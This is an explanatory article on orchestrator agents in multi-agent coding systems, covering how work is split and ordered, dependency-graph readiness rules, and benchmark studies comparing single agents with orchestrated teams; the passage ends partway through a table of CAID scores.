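# Central orchestrator agents in multi-agent coding systems: coordination cost, shared files and the spread of errors

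## What a central orchestrator does

A multi-agent coding system is software in which several AI agents work on one program. In many such systems one agent, the orchestrator, plans the job, hands out its parts, decides when each part starts, and accepts or rejects the results. The agents that do the parts are called workers. Papers and product manuals also call the orchestrator a manager, main agent, lead or coordinator, and a worker a subagent or an engineer. These teams are usually compared with a single agent that does the whole job.

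### Agents, harnesses and repositories

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next request. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes three phases of this loop that blend into each other: gathering context, acting, and verifying the result.

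The harness is the software around the model. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts among its parts the tools, the memory, the sandbox (a closed-off area where commands run) and the permission limits. The distinction between model and harness matters in practice because the harness enforces its limits whatever the model writes, whereas the model may fail to follow an instruction.

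A model can forget earlier information because its context window is limited. The window holds everything the model can take into account at one step: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has read and the output of its commands. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may disappear. Each worker has its own window, which is a large part of the appeal of using workers. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, recommends moving test logs and exploration notes out of the main conversation, where they bury the requirements and decisions.

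All these agents change a repository, which is a project's files together with the history of their changes, usually kept with the version-control tool git. Tests are short programs that run the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. A branch is a separate line of changes, and a merge combines two branches into one. A worktree is an extra directory with its own copy of the files on some branch, so two agents can edit their own copies of a file at the same time without overwriting each other's changes.

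### One job, from request to final test

An invented example is a small expense tracker with four files. models.py defines the shared record type for an expense, which has a date, a category and an amount in cents. storage.py saves and loads expenses, and report.py adds them up by month. Both depend on models.py. cli.py contains the commands that a user types, and depends on both storage.py and report.py.

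The user's request is one sentence: record a currency for every expense, and show separate monthly totals for each currency.

The orchestrator starts by reading the four files and making a plan. The record type has to change first, because storage.py and report.py both use it. Those two can then change at the same time, since neither uses the other. The commands in cli.py come last. The orchestrator also decides that the new field will be called "currency" and hold a three-letter code such as EUR, because leaving this open would cause trouble later.

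Next it writes a brief for each worker. Once the worker on models.py has finished and the orchestrator has merged its change, the worker on storage.py might receive this:

> Expense records in models.py now have a "currency" field that holds a three-letter code. Change storage.py so that saving and loading keep it. Files from older versions have no currency field, so read their rows as EUR. Edit only storage.py and its tests. Run those tests. Report what you changed, which tests passed, and any questions you could not settle.

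The brief is detailed because the worker may have little else to go on. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code worker receives its own standing instructions and basic facts such as the working directory, and most workers also load the project's instruction file. Workers do not see the conversation in which the user explained the job, unless the orchestrator starts them as a "fork", with a copy of that conversation. If the brief omits the rule about older files, the worker has to guess it.

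The worker then runs its own loop in its own worktree. It reads storage.py, edits it, runs the tests, finds that loading an old file causes a crash, and fixes it. Meanwhile, another worker does the same for report.py. Each sends the orchestrator a short summary. The orchestrator sees only that the tests passed, not the crash or the fix. This keeps these details out of the orchestrator's window, but it now relies on a summary it did not write.

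The orchestrator reviews both changes and merges them. The worker on cli.py can begin only after this merge, using a copy that contains all the work so far. After the last merge, the orchestrator runs all the tests together. It may also run a trial in which it enters one expense in euros and one in dollars, then prints the month's report. These checks can reveal faults between storage.py and report.py for the first time, because the worker on each file tested a copy that lacked the other's change. If the trial fails, the orchestrator writes a new brief and part of the cycle starts again.

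### Order, shared files and acceptance

The orchestrator in this story has three powers. It decides which agents work and when. It decides who may change shared files such as models.py, and when a change reaches the other agents. It also decides whether a result counts as finished. Real systems assign these powers separately, so two products with the word "orchestrator" in their manuals can differ a lot in which ones the orchestrator has.

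Codex's main agent controls much of the order in which work happens. According to OpenAI's reference page *Subagents*, it starts workers, passes on follow-up instructions, and waits for all the requested results before it answers. The harness limits this control. For part of 2026, Codex by default kept at most six agent threads open at once and did not let workers start their own workers. OpenAI explained the second limit by saying that deeper nesting can turn one broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which adds to costs.

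Either the harness or the plan can control which files each agent edits. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code worker with its own worktree runs its commands there, and the harness blocks commands that would redirect git to the main copy. Agent teams, another Claude Code feature, don't have this separation. Anthropic tells users to give each agent in a team a different set of files, so protecting a file such as models.py depends on how well the plan divides the work.

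Acceptance is the power that systems most often split up. A harness can take over the mechanical part. When OpenAI's Codex runs a batch of similar jobs, each worker must submit a result exactly once, and the software marks an error for any worker that stops without doing so. This check catches missing results but not wrong ones. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, the developer Oskar Groth (2026) describes an orchestrator that builds nothing itself. It delegates each outcome to a worker with its own branch and worktree, a fresh agent reviews the finished change, and the merge follows only after review and clearance. Questions of taste, direction and money go to Groth. His orchestrator therefore has much control over order but rather little over acceptance, probably by design.

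An orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. Anthropic draws the distinction by who holds the plan. When Claude is the orchestrator, it decides turn by turn which worker to start next, and every result goes into its context window. In a "dynamic workflow", a JavaScript script holds the loops, branching and intermediate results, and only the final answer enters Claude's context window. For the expense tracker, a script of a few lines would run the worker on models.py, run the next two side by side, wait for both, then run the last. Suppose the worker on storage.py reports that old files need a one-time conversion. A model can add a fifth assignment when it reads the report, but a script can do so only if its author foresaw the case. Claude usually writes the script, so a model still does the planning but finishes it before the workers start.

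### Five arrangements

For research on agent teams, the most useful vocabulary is coarser than that of product manuals and sorts systems by who may send messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study by researchers at Google and MIT, compares five arrangements across nine models. The last column of the table below applies each arrangement to one decision in the invented example, what to name the new currency field.

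| Arrangement | Who may message whom | Message exchanges | How the agents settle the field name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one agent works alone | 0 | The agent picks a name and remembers it |
| Independent | Each worker hands its result to a collector; workers never talk | 1, a constant | Each worker picks a name, and the names may differ |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each worker; workers never talk to each other | r × n | The orchestrator puts one name in every brief |
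| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent; nobody is in charge | d × n | The agents discuss it until they agree |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each worker, plus some messages between workers | r × n plus the messages between workers | The orchestrator decides, and workers can check with each other |

Here n is the number of workers, r the number of orchestrator rounds, and d the number of discussion rounds. In a centralised system, the orchestrator sends each worker a message and gets a reply in every round, so one round takes n exchanges and r rounds take r × n. Four workers and three rounds take twelve exchanges, and a fifth worker would add three more. Messages are only a small part of the work, however. If each worker calls its model up to k times per round, the workers make at most r × n × k calls in total, and the orchestrator adds roughly one per round. With four workers,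 three rounds and k = 10, the workers make at most 120 calls and the orchestrator makes about three.

These formulas assume that all n workers run in parallel in every round, so the job takes r rounds in sequence regardless of the number of workers. The expense tracker doesn't meet this assumption. Its four workers need only four exchanges if nothing goes wrong, one brief and one report each, but they work in three stages because storage.py and report.py depend on models.py, and cli.py depends on storage.py and report.py. The formulas give the right number of messages but overstate how much work runs in parallel. Most programs have some dependencies of this kind, so it helps to consider the number of messages separately from the amount of parallel work.

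The independent arrangement in the study is a control rather than a realistic design for a serious coding tool. Its collector joins the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues chose this deliberately so that any gain over a single agent must come from parallel work, since nothing corrects errors. A bad result for this arrangement is therefore weak evidence against a team whose orchestrator reads what it merges.

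Claude Code supports several of these arrangements, so the product name alone doesn't identify which one is in use. Its ordinary subagents report only to the conversation that started them, so they form a centralised team. Sessions that a user starts from the "agent view" screen report results only to the user, according to Anthropic. This is close to the independent form, with the user collecting and ideally comparing the results. Agent teams, which are experimental and off by default, are hybrid. One session leads, assigns tasks and combines results, but Anthropic says the other members also message each other directly.

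Labels such as "centralised" describe only the pattern of messages between agents. Kim and colleagues treat that pattern as one design choice among several, alongside the agents' specialisation, their memory and the way the system combines results. Two centralised teams can have the same lines of communication but differ in whether workers share one copy of the files. In both, all communication passes through the orchestrator, which can therefore check each result before it reaches another agent. The orchestrator can also become a bottleneck, since every report takes up space in its context window. If a worker leaves something it learned out of its report, the rest of the team doesn't receive it.

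### From fixed roles to hired workers

The early systems divided labour among agents but didn't have much of an orchestrator in the present sense. ChatDev (Chen Qian and colleagues, 2023) imitated a small software company. Agents with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester went through design, coding and testing in a set sequence, mostly talking in pairs. MetaGPT (Sirui Hong and colleagues, 2023) relied more on written documents. Its product manager wrote requirements, its architect a system design and its project manager a task list, and each put the document in a shared pool for the next role to read. Kim and colleagues credit this kind of workflow with limiting "hallucination cascades", in which something one agent made up becomes the next agent's starting point.

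In both systems, the designers had fixed the roles and their order before any job arrived, so the expense tracker would have passed through the same departments as a video game. Later coding products let the main agent assemble a team for each job, so it might use three workers for one request and none for the next. In March 2026, the developer and blogger Simon Willison listed documentation for the pattern from several companies and called it "widely supported in coding agents now" (Willison, 2026).

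According to OpenAI, in the first half of 2026 Codex started worker agents only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September, Codex on a user's own machine also delegated when a project's instruction file called for it. ChatGPT Work, a related product that runs on OpenAI's servers, could delegate unasked at its highest setting, Ultra, if parallel agents would clearly improve speed or quality. OpenAI still advises starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploration, tests and summaries, and taking more care when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict.

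When Anthropic redesigned its desktop app in April 2026, it described the user as "in the orchestrator seat", with many things in flight. Five months later, it introduced a new version of Projects in which Claude can take that role. The user describes the desired outcome in one central conversation, and Claude splits up the task and starts parallel sessions where needed, as Ben (2026) reported in *Claude Code* for the German news site ifun.de. The sessions run in the cloud and share repositories, instructions and memory, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*. The feature was still in beta at the end of November, when Anthropic extended it to business customers, according to *Anthropic Brings Redesigned Claude Projects to Team and Enterprise Plans* (EconoTimes, 2026).

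Groth describes switching to an orchestrator while developing the app Backdrop. Through August 2026, Groth usually ran several agent threads at once, with no agent coordinating them, and copied and pasted information between them. The app's main branch rarely gained more than 25 commits (recorded changes) in a week. With an orchestrator in Codex, the weekly count was between 65 and 92, and after a move to Claude Code at the end of September it reached 1,516 in one week. These counts are poor evidence that orchestration itself caused the increase. The last and largest jump came when the setup was unchanged but the model was new, and Groth attributes it to that model, Opus 5.5. Groth had also often worked for a day or more before committing anything, so the earlier counts understate the earlier work. Commit counts also measure only activity, since a commit can contain a feature, a typo or the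 repair of another agent's mistake.

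## Deciding between one agent and an orchestrated team

To judge whether an orchestrator was worth having, we need to know how a single agent would have done the same job. Groth's commit counts can't show that. Much of the early advice also lacked this comparison, because it came from companies describing what had worked for them. That advice still helps explain how agent teams go wrong, and we can now check some of it against controlled experiments.

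### Conflicting decisions, and the exception for research

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that most developers should not build teams of agents. The blog post *Context Engineering* (2025) gives the two principles behind the argument. First, agents should share the full record of each other's actions, because individual messages leave too much out. Second, every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that act separately may make conflicting ones.

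For example, suppose the orchestrator's briefs for the expense tracker define a currency as a three-letter code but don't mention capitals. The worker on storage.py saves whatever the user typed, including "eur". The worker on report.py assumes capitals and groups expenses by exact spelling. Both workers followed their briefs and both sets of tests pass, yet the monthly report now has two totals for euros. A single agent would probably have used one rule for both files. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, likens such handoffs to a game of telephone.

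The risk is real, but the argument doesn't show how often it matters. A single agent can also run into it by losing track of its early decisions on a long job.

In the same week, Anthropic seemed to make the opposite case when it described its research system, in which an orchestrator coordinates workers. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) says Anthropic reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in that system's performance. On this account, workers help largely because they let a system use more tokens on a question. Anthropic also said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found the two posts largely compatible in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, arguing that teams of agents that mostly read are easier to build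 than teams that write.

Both companies have since refined their positions. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that Cognition now uses teams in which several agents contribute ideas or analysis but only one stream of edits reaches the code. Yan still saw little real use of agent swarms that write code in parallel.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises many business customers to fold workers back into the main agent. In several deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools only when needed often gave better results than a team or one enormous prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. One company that used about a dozen specialist workers for customer service struggled to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic attributes such problems to the habit of giving each department its own worker, mirroring the organisation chart. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät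 von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, adds that one unnamed customer measured roughly double the speed after folding its workers back into the main agent.

This is weak evidence about coding, since many of these agents answer customers and Anthropic chose the examples. The exceptions apply better to coding. Anthropic would keep workers when a crowded context window measurably hurts results, when parallel tasks need fresh windows that can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. The company also hasn't given up on large teams. In November 2026 it described 1,000 agents reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job where software can check each step.

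### Sixty random programming tasks

Lyu and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single Codex agent and to a Codex orchestrator allowed to start up to 20 workers at once. They randomly drew 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, ten from each of three difficulty levels. In NL2Repo, the agent has to write a Python library from a written description. In ProgramBench, the agent has to write new source code that behaves identically to an existing program, called the reference program. It gets the program's documentation and a working copy that it may run but not take apart. The score is the share of hidden tests the result passes, so the agent must judge for itself when the task is done.

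The prompts differed by one sentence, which let the orchestrator delegate when useful and decide how many workers to use and how to divide the work. All agents edited the same workspace, without separate worktrees. A run ended when the agent declared the job complete or after four hours.

| Model and benchmark | Score alone | Score with workers | Cost alone | Cost with workers | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
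| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 | 2.6 |

Lyu and colleagues priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the dollar figures for the newer two really compare token use.

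Workers therefore added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and some of that gain may be due to chance. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the gain is -3.3 to 8.4 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of the average gain comes from one task, hush, on which the single agent scored 13%. The median gain was 1.5 points. Still, the team had the higher average with every model, so a small benefit seems more likely than none.

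Teams do less well when compared with a single agent at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues saved and scored the code every five minutes, so they could compare scores at the same level of spending. After $3 on ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had reached 67.6%, while the team scored zero because it had no working program yet. Comparing them at $3 is a bit unfair, since nobody would stop a team that early, but the single agent kept its lead up to about $23, four times what it usually spent. When the workers ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose input tokens cost a twentieth as much, the team scored below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

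On ProgramBench, the median gain on hard tasks was 2.0, 5.6 and 8.4 points for the three models in order of release, compared with at most 1.7 points on easier tasks. NL2Repo showed no such pattern. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Samway and colleagues, who ran a team of their own design on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on easy ones. Using a team only for hard tasks is a sensible default for the workers built into Codex, but it may not hold for other teams or benchmarks.

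### The atlas task, and why agents stop too soon

Workers in these teams often did research instead of writing the program. In one full round of 30 ProgramBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, only two of the 331 workers the orchestrators started wrote any product code. The others mostly tried out the reference program and reported what it did. This is close to the arrangement Yan came to favour in 2026, in which many agents investigate and one writes.

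Lyu and colleagues therefore suspected that the benefit came from checking, and that a single agent could do this itself. To test this, they added a short instruction to the single agent's prompt, telling it to run every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing code, record the exact results, and check each one before finishing. The clearest case is atlas, a tool for managing database structures.

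| Model | Alone | With workers | Alone, told to probe first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% ($2.2) | 77% ($31.0) | 75% ($3.8) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% ($3.5) | 79% ($9.7) | 73% ($1.6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% ($4.7) | 90% ($11.7) | 88% ($5.0) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, using workers raised the score by 30 points for about $29, while the instruction raised it by 28 points for $1.60. None of the workers on atlas wrote any of the final program. GPT-6.1 Sol had little left to gain, because the single agent worked longer and reached 88% without help.

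Lyu and colleagues read the endings of 17 single-agent runs by the older model on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped as soon as its own narrow checks passed. On skeema, another database tool, it never tested its program against a database it could reach.

Atlas makes the instruction look more effective than it usually is. Across 16 hard ProgramBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, workers added 8.8 points on average and the instruction added 6.7, but the medians were 4.9 and 1.3. Five tasks gained 12 points or more from the instruction, while most of the others barely changed. The instruction's average effect was 0.8 points with GPT-6 Sol and slightly negative with GPT-6.1 Sol. It also didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh.

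On NL2Repo, which has no reference program, Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the written description, and scores fell on all four tasks they tried. Better feedback did help on sqlparse, a library for reading database queries. When they gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests, the single agent scored 86.7% on the remaining tests and two team runs scored 86.1% and 87.0%. Without those tests, the single agent had averaged 71.5% and the team 82.0%. Feedback that can prove the agent wrong therefore seems to be what matters, and a prompt to "check more" helps only if such feedback exists.

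Lyu and colleagues conclude that workers help less when the models are newer, since the average gain on the 16 hard tasks fell from 8.8 to 2.8 points.

 

These numbers can also be read another way. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose with each new model, as the figures above show. The average gain fell largely because of atlas and three similar tasks, where the oldest model had stopped very early, and because of one very bad team run on a task called quinn.

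### Jobs that run for many hours

Lyu and colleagues also removed early stopping on three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses style sheets; and solar, a compiler. Whenever an agent said it was finished, it received a message with the time remaining and a request to continue. They now instructed the orchestrator to use workers aggressively, give each its own module and never let two write the same file.

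With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team scored higher than the single agent on delta, the same on lightningcss and lower on solar. On delta, the team reached 91.5% in 8.5 hours for $1,201, while the single agent reached 75.2% in 20 hours for $260. The team had already reached 84.0% when it had spent $260, so its higher spending doesn't explain the whole gap. On solar, the team reached 46.0% and the single agent 66.4%, and two more team runs also scored below the single agent.

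One possible explanation for the result on delta is that each worker starts with an empty conversation, without the habits of a long session. Lyu and colleagues tested this without workers. They took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and either resumed the old session or started a new one every three hours. The new sessions were ahead after the first hour in all six cases, across three tasks and two models, but finished clearly higher in only one, delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. In that case, at a total cost of $153, two chains of new sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, a team starting from nothing had reached 90.1%, and the agent that kept its old conversation had reached 82.5%. The old session's notes listed syntax highlighting as the only open item, and 52 of its next 55 comparisons dealt with it, although only one of the 173 failing tests did.

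The other explanation is modularity, the division of code into separate files and short functions. Lyu and colleagues observed this difference but didn't test its effect. On delta, GPT-5.6 Sol alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, whereas the team wrote 22 files. Fresh sessions didn't close the gap between the single agent and the team with that model, so modularity remains a possible explanation. But the evidence is weak, because on lightningcss the same model alone also wrote a single file and still matched the team.

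Dividing work into modules can also cause failures. In an extra run on lua, a programming-language interpreter, the orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a different worker. Two of the libraries needed a connection to the core to find out which functions were currently running. No agent was assigned to provide it, which is an example of the problem Yan raised. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 depended on that connection. The team scored 90.1% after two hours and the single agent 94.5% after four.

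On quinn, a networking library, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.7% alone and 68.4% with workers. One worker's module made every client call wait 30 seconds, but the team had also stopped with one feature missing. On solar, the orchestrator itself added a check that rejected valid programs, then tested the change only on one-line programs that could not trigger the fault. However, the team had never passed most of the tests behind the gap between the solo and team scores on solar.

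### The same comparison on Claude Code

A smaller replication used Opus 5.5 on Claude Code, with ten tasks from each benchmark and one run per setup. On ProgramBench, the average score rose from 90.7% for a single agent to 95.5% with workers, at 3.1 times the cost. On four tasks the orchestrator started 4 to 13 workers, and three of those tasks gained 12.6 to 18.6 points. On the other six it started at most two, and the scores barely differed. On NL2Repo, the team scored 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%, almost entirely because the team left out helper code on one task.

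In longer runs, Opus 5.5 with workers beat Opus 5.5 alone on both the delta and solar tasks, at about twice the cost. On Codex, the single agent had done better on solar. Opus 5.5's workers often wrote code, while most of GPT-5.6 Sol's did not. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were also allowed to delegate on these tasks but never did. Results for workers therefore partly reflect how a particular model uses them.

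### Should the team go first?

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, advise starting with a team and conclude that using one as a fallback wastes time and money. Their system, CAID, has an orchestrator and gives each worker its own worktree. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.2 alone and 63.3 with two workers. Trying the single agent first and then the team raised the score only to 66.8, while runtime rose from 2,080 to 3,884 seconds and cost from 6.5 to 9.7.

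Those totals assume that both the single agent and the team attempt every task, since 3,884 seconds is exactly the sum of the single agent's 1,804 and the team's 2,080. That assumption is harsh, because a user who is happy with the first attempt would never start the second.

Let c₁ be the cost of a single attempt, c₂ the cost of a team attempt, and p the share of single attempts that the user accepts. Trying the single agent first, and the team only if the user rejects the result, costs c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂ on average. This is less than c₂ whenever p is greater than c₁/c₂. The last column below applies this rule to the costs Geng and Neubig report.

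| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with team | Cost alone | Cost with team | Single first is cheaper if the user accepts more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 51% |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 42% |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 60% |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 23% |
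| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 34% |

The same rule works for time, but the threshold can be much higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, the threshold is 87%, because the team took only slightly longer than the single agent. The rule also assumes that the user can recognise a good result. Without a reliable check, p is unknown and the user may accept a bad first attempt.

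The two studies' results are more alike than their advice. With its strongest model, CAID gained about 6 points at two to four times the cost, which is close to the upper end of what Lyu and colleagues found. The main exception is MiniMax 2.5 on PaperBench, which gained 25.6 points from a very low starting score. Weaker models probably explain some of the difference, as Kim and colleagues also found that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger.

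The baselines differ too. Geng and Neubig raised their single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 and saw little improvement. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only 67 steps on average on PaperBench, so a higher limit would often have changed nothing. Lyu and colleagues changed what the agent did, by telling it to probe, asking it to continue or clearing its conversation. Geng and Neubig tried none of these, so their result doesn't show that a single agent improved in these ways would lose to a team.

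Lyu and colleagues may have understated what a well-isolated team can do, at least with models whose workers write code, because their Codex workers shared one workspace, while CAID's workers had separate worktrees. In Geng and Neubig's test on PaperBench, a team with a shared workspace scored 55.5, below the single agent. Missing feedback can't be the full explanation, because the single agent also trailed the team on Commit0, where agents can run the tests that decide their score.

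Neither study ran the decisive test, which would compare CAID with an improved single agent on the same current model at equal cost. For now, starting with one agent looks like the better default for strong models. Starting with a team makes sense when single attempts usually fail, or when a failed first attempt would waste too much time.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Find a check that can prove the result wrong.** An existing program, a test suite or a set of worked examples will do. If there is none, write one before paying for more agents.
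2. **Run one agent with that check in its instructions.** Ask it to test unusual inputs as well as the obvious ones, and use the strongest model the budget allows.
3. **When it stops, run checks it didn't write.** If they fail, ask it to continue. If it keeps returning to the same small area, start a new session on the same code.
4. **Add workers that only read.** Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests side tasks that don't need the whole project's context, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins. One agent still makes all the edits.
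5. **Let workers write only if the job divides cleanly.** The orchestrator should be able to name the files each worker owns and who provides every connection between them. If it can't, keep a single writer.
6. **Compare both setups on your own jobs.** Use several tasks and more than one run of each, since a single pair of runs can easily differ by 7 points through chance. Record cost and time along with quality.
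7. **Set the default from those records.** Start with one agent if users accept more than c₁/c₂ of its results, and with a team if they accept fewer and the team's results are better. Repeat the comparison when the model changes.

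## Splitting the work and setting its order

Workers that write code need a plan that names the parts of the job and the order in which they can start. Geng and Neubig's centralised system, CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation), is a good one to study because they published its prompts along with its algorithm. In early trials they let agents split jobs freely, and the agents missed important parts. CAID's orchestrator therefore has to work out a dependency graph, a diagram of which parts need which others, before it hands out any work.

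### CAID's loop

A run on a code library goes roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator reads the repository and gets it into a state where it runs. If a function is missing altogether, the orchestrator adds a stub, which has a name and inputs but no working body, and commits it to the main branch.
2. It builds the dependency graph from the files' import statements and from the files that each test exercises.
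3. It divides the work into at most N groups, where N is the maximum number of workers. Files that depend heavily on each other, or in a circle, go to the same worker.
4. It assigns parts whose prerequisites it has already merged. It favours parts that let tests run early or that come early in the chain of dependencies.
5. Each worker edits its own worktree, runs the relevant tests, fixes what fails and commits the result.
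6. When a commit arrives, the orchestrator tries to merge it. If git reports a conflict, the worker that made the commit fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.
7. The orchestrator updates its record of what is done and gives the free worker another part, or leaves it idle if nothing is ready. The loop continues until it has merged everything or a limit ends the run.

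The assignments are in JSON, a text format with named fields that ordinary software can check. With CAID's fields, the storage.py assignment in the expense tracker could look like this:

```json
{
  "engineer_id": "worker-1",
  "task_id": "storage-currency",
  "file_path": "storage.py",
  "functions_to_implement": ["save_expenses", "load_expenses"],
  "complexity": "simple",
  "instruction": "Expenses now have a currency field: three capital letters. Keep it when saving and loading. Read older rows as EUR."
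}
```

A few lines of code could reject an assignment without a file, or two assignments for the same file, but couldn't detect a gap in the instruction, such as a missing rule about capitals. The first plan also lists the remaining tasks, each with the files it depends on.

"Asynchronous" in the name means that the orchestrator responds to each commit as it comes in. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without parallel workers in 2,124 runs, describes one run that shows the risk of waiting for a whole batch instead. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, its orchestrator gave 22 commands to 20 workers in one batch and waited for the whole batch to return, assuming that workers had two hours. Two workers reported back before minute 27,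 and five others had written files without reporting. The orchestrator did nothing with these reports or files before time ran out, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

### The readiness rule on the expense tracker

Let V be the set of parts and E the set of edges, where an edge (u, v) means that part v depends on part u. Let Cₜ be the set of parts that the orchestrator has merged by round t. CAID's rule is:

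Readyₜ(v) ⇔ u ∈ Cₜ for every edge (u, v) ∈ E

In words, a part may start once the orchestrator has merged everything it depends on. The expense tracker has four parts and four edges: models.py → storage.py, models.py → report.py, storage.py → cli.py and report.py → cli.py. With two workers, and storage.py finishing before report.py, the rule gives this sequence:

| Merged so far | Newly ready | What the orchestrator does |
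|---|---|---|
| Nothing | models.py | Assigns it; the other worker waits |
| models.py | storage.py, report.py | Assigns one to each worker |
| models.py, storage.py | Nothing | Leaves one worker idle, because cli.py still needs report.py |
| models.py, storage.py, report.py | cli.py | Assigns it to either worker |
| All four | Nothing | Does a final review |

Work on models.py can start immediately because it depends on no other part. A finished part does not satisfy a dependency until it is merged, because the next worker's copy of the code would lack it.

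Taken literally, the formula also holds for parts that are already done or in progress, so a program that uses it must store a status for each part. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) includes status in its definition of the "frontier", which contains only pending parts with no unfinished prerequisites.

### Missing edges and false edges

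The rule can't correct a wrong graph. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls inaccurate dependencies the central risk and distinguishes two errors. If an edge is missing, two workers may run at once and invalidate each other's assumptions. Without the edge from report.py to cli.py, for example, a worker could start on the commands while the monthly report still had its old form. A false edge makes one part wait for another unnecessarily. For example, adding an edge from storage.py to report.py would turn the tracker's three stages into four.

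Some tasks can be done in either order but not at the same time, usually because they change the same file. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which describes a planning tool for people who run several coding agents, separates these shared-file conflicts from "output dependencies", which fix an order. Jarmak's version of the readiness rule covers both by letting a task start only if its prerequisites are complete and no running task needs the same resources.

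Jarmak gives an example with six tasks that all seemed ready. A check before the start showed that four of them changed the same adapter file and its test. The other two tasks and one of the four then ran in parallel, and the remaining three followed one at a time, starting with the lowest risk. Jarmak didn't keep the logs, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it saves time.

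A check for shared files misses some conflicts, because two tasks can also collide through a database schema, a shared test fixture or a rule that applies across several files. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that graphs written by language models tend to include explicit dependencies but omit shared naming conventions, formatting choices and other design decisions. The "eur" and "EUR" problem in the expense tracker is an example, because the graph has no edge between storage.py and report.py. Adding one would make the second worker wait just to learn a spelling rule. It's better to settle the rule first and put it in both briefs.

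Other dependencies become clear only during the work. Mieczkowski and colleagues built LATTE, a system in which workers can propose new tasks and the orchestrator maintains the task graph. They compared it with a version whose graph stayed fixed after planning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in teams of five. On debugging, where much of the work is unknown at the start, LATTE scored 100% and the fixed version scored 44%. On extending a library, where the required functions were known in advance, both scored 40%. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of revising the graph, because the fixed version also couldn't reassign a task when a worker stalled.

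### CAID's scores

Geng and Neubig tested CAID with three models on the 16 Python libraries of Commit0-Lite and on 20 papers from PaperBench. In Commit0-Lite, the agent gets a library whose functions have no bodies and has to make the tests pass. CAID used four workers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench, where another model, gpt-5-mini, graded the code. The file structure helps much less on PaperBench, because the orchestrator has to infer the parts and their order from the paper. The single agent ran in the same harness on the same model.

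| Benchmark and model | Alone | CAID | Gain in points | p, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 6.0 | 0.006 |
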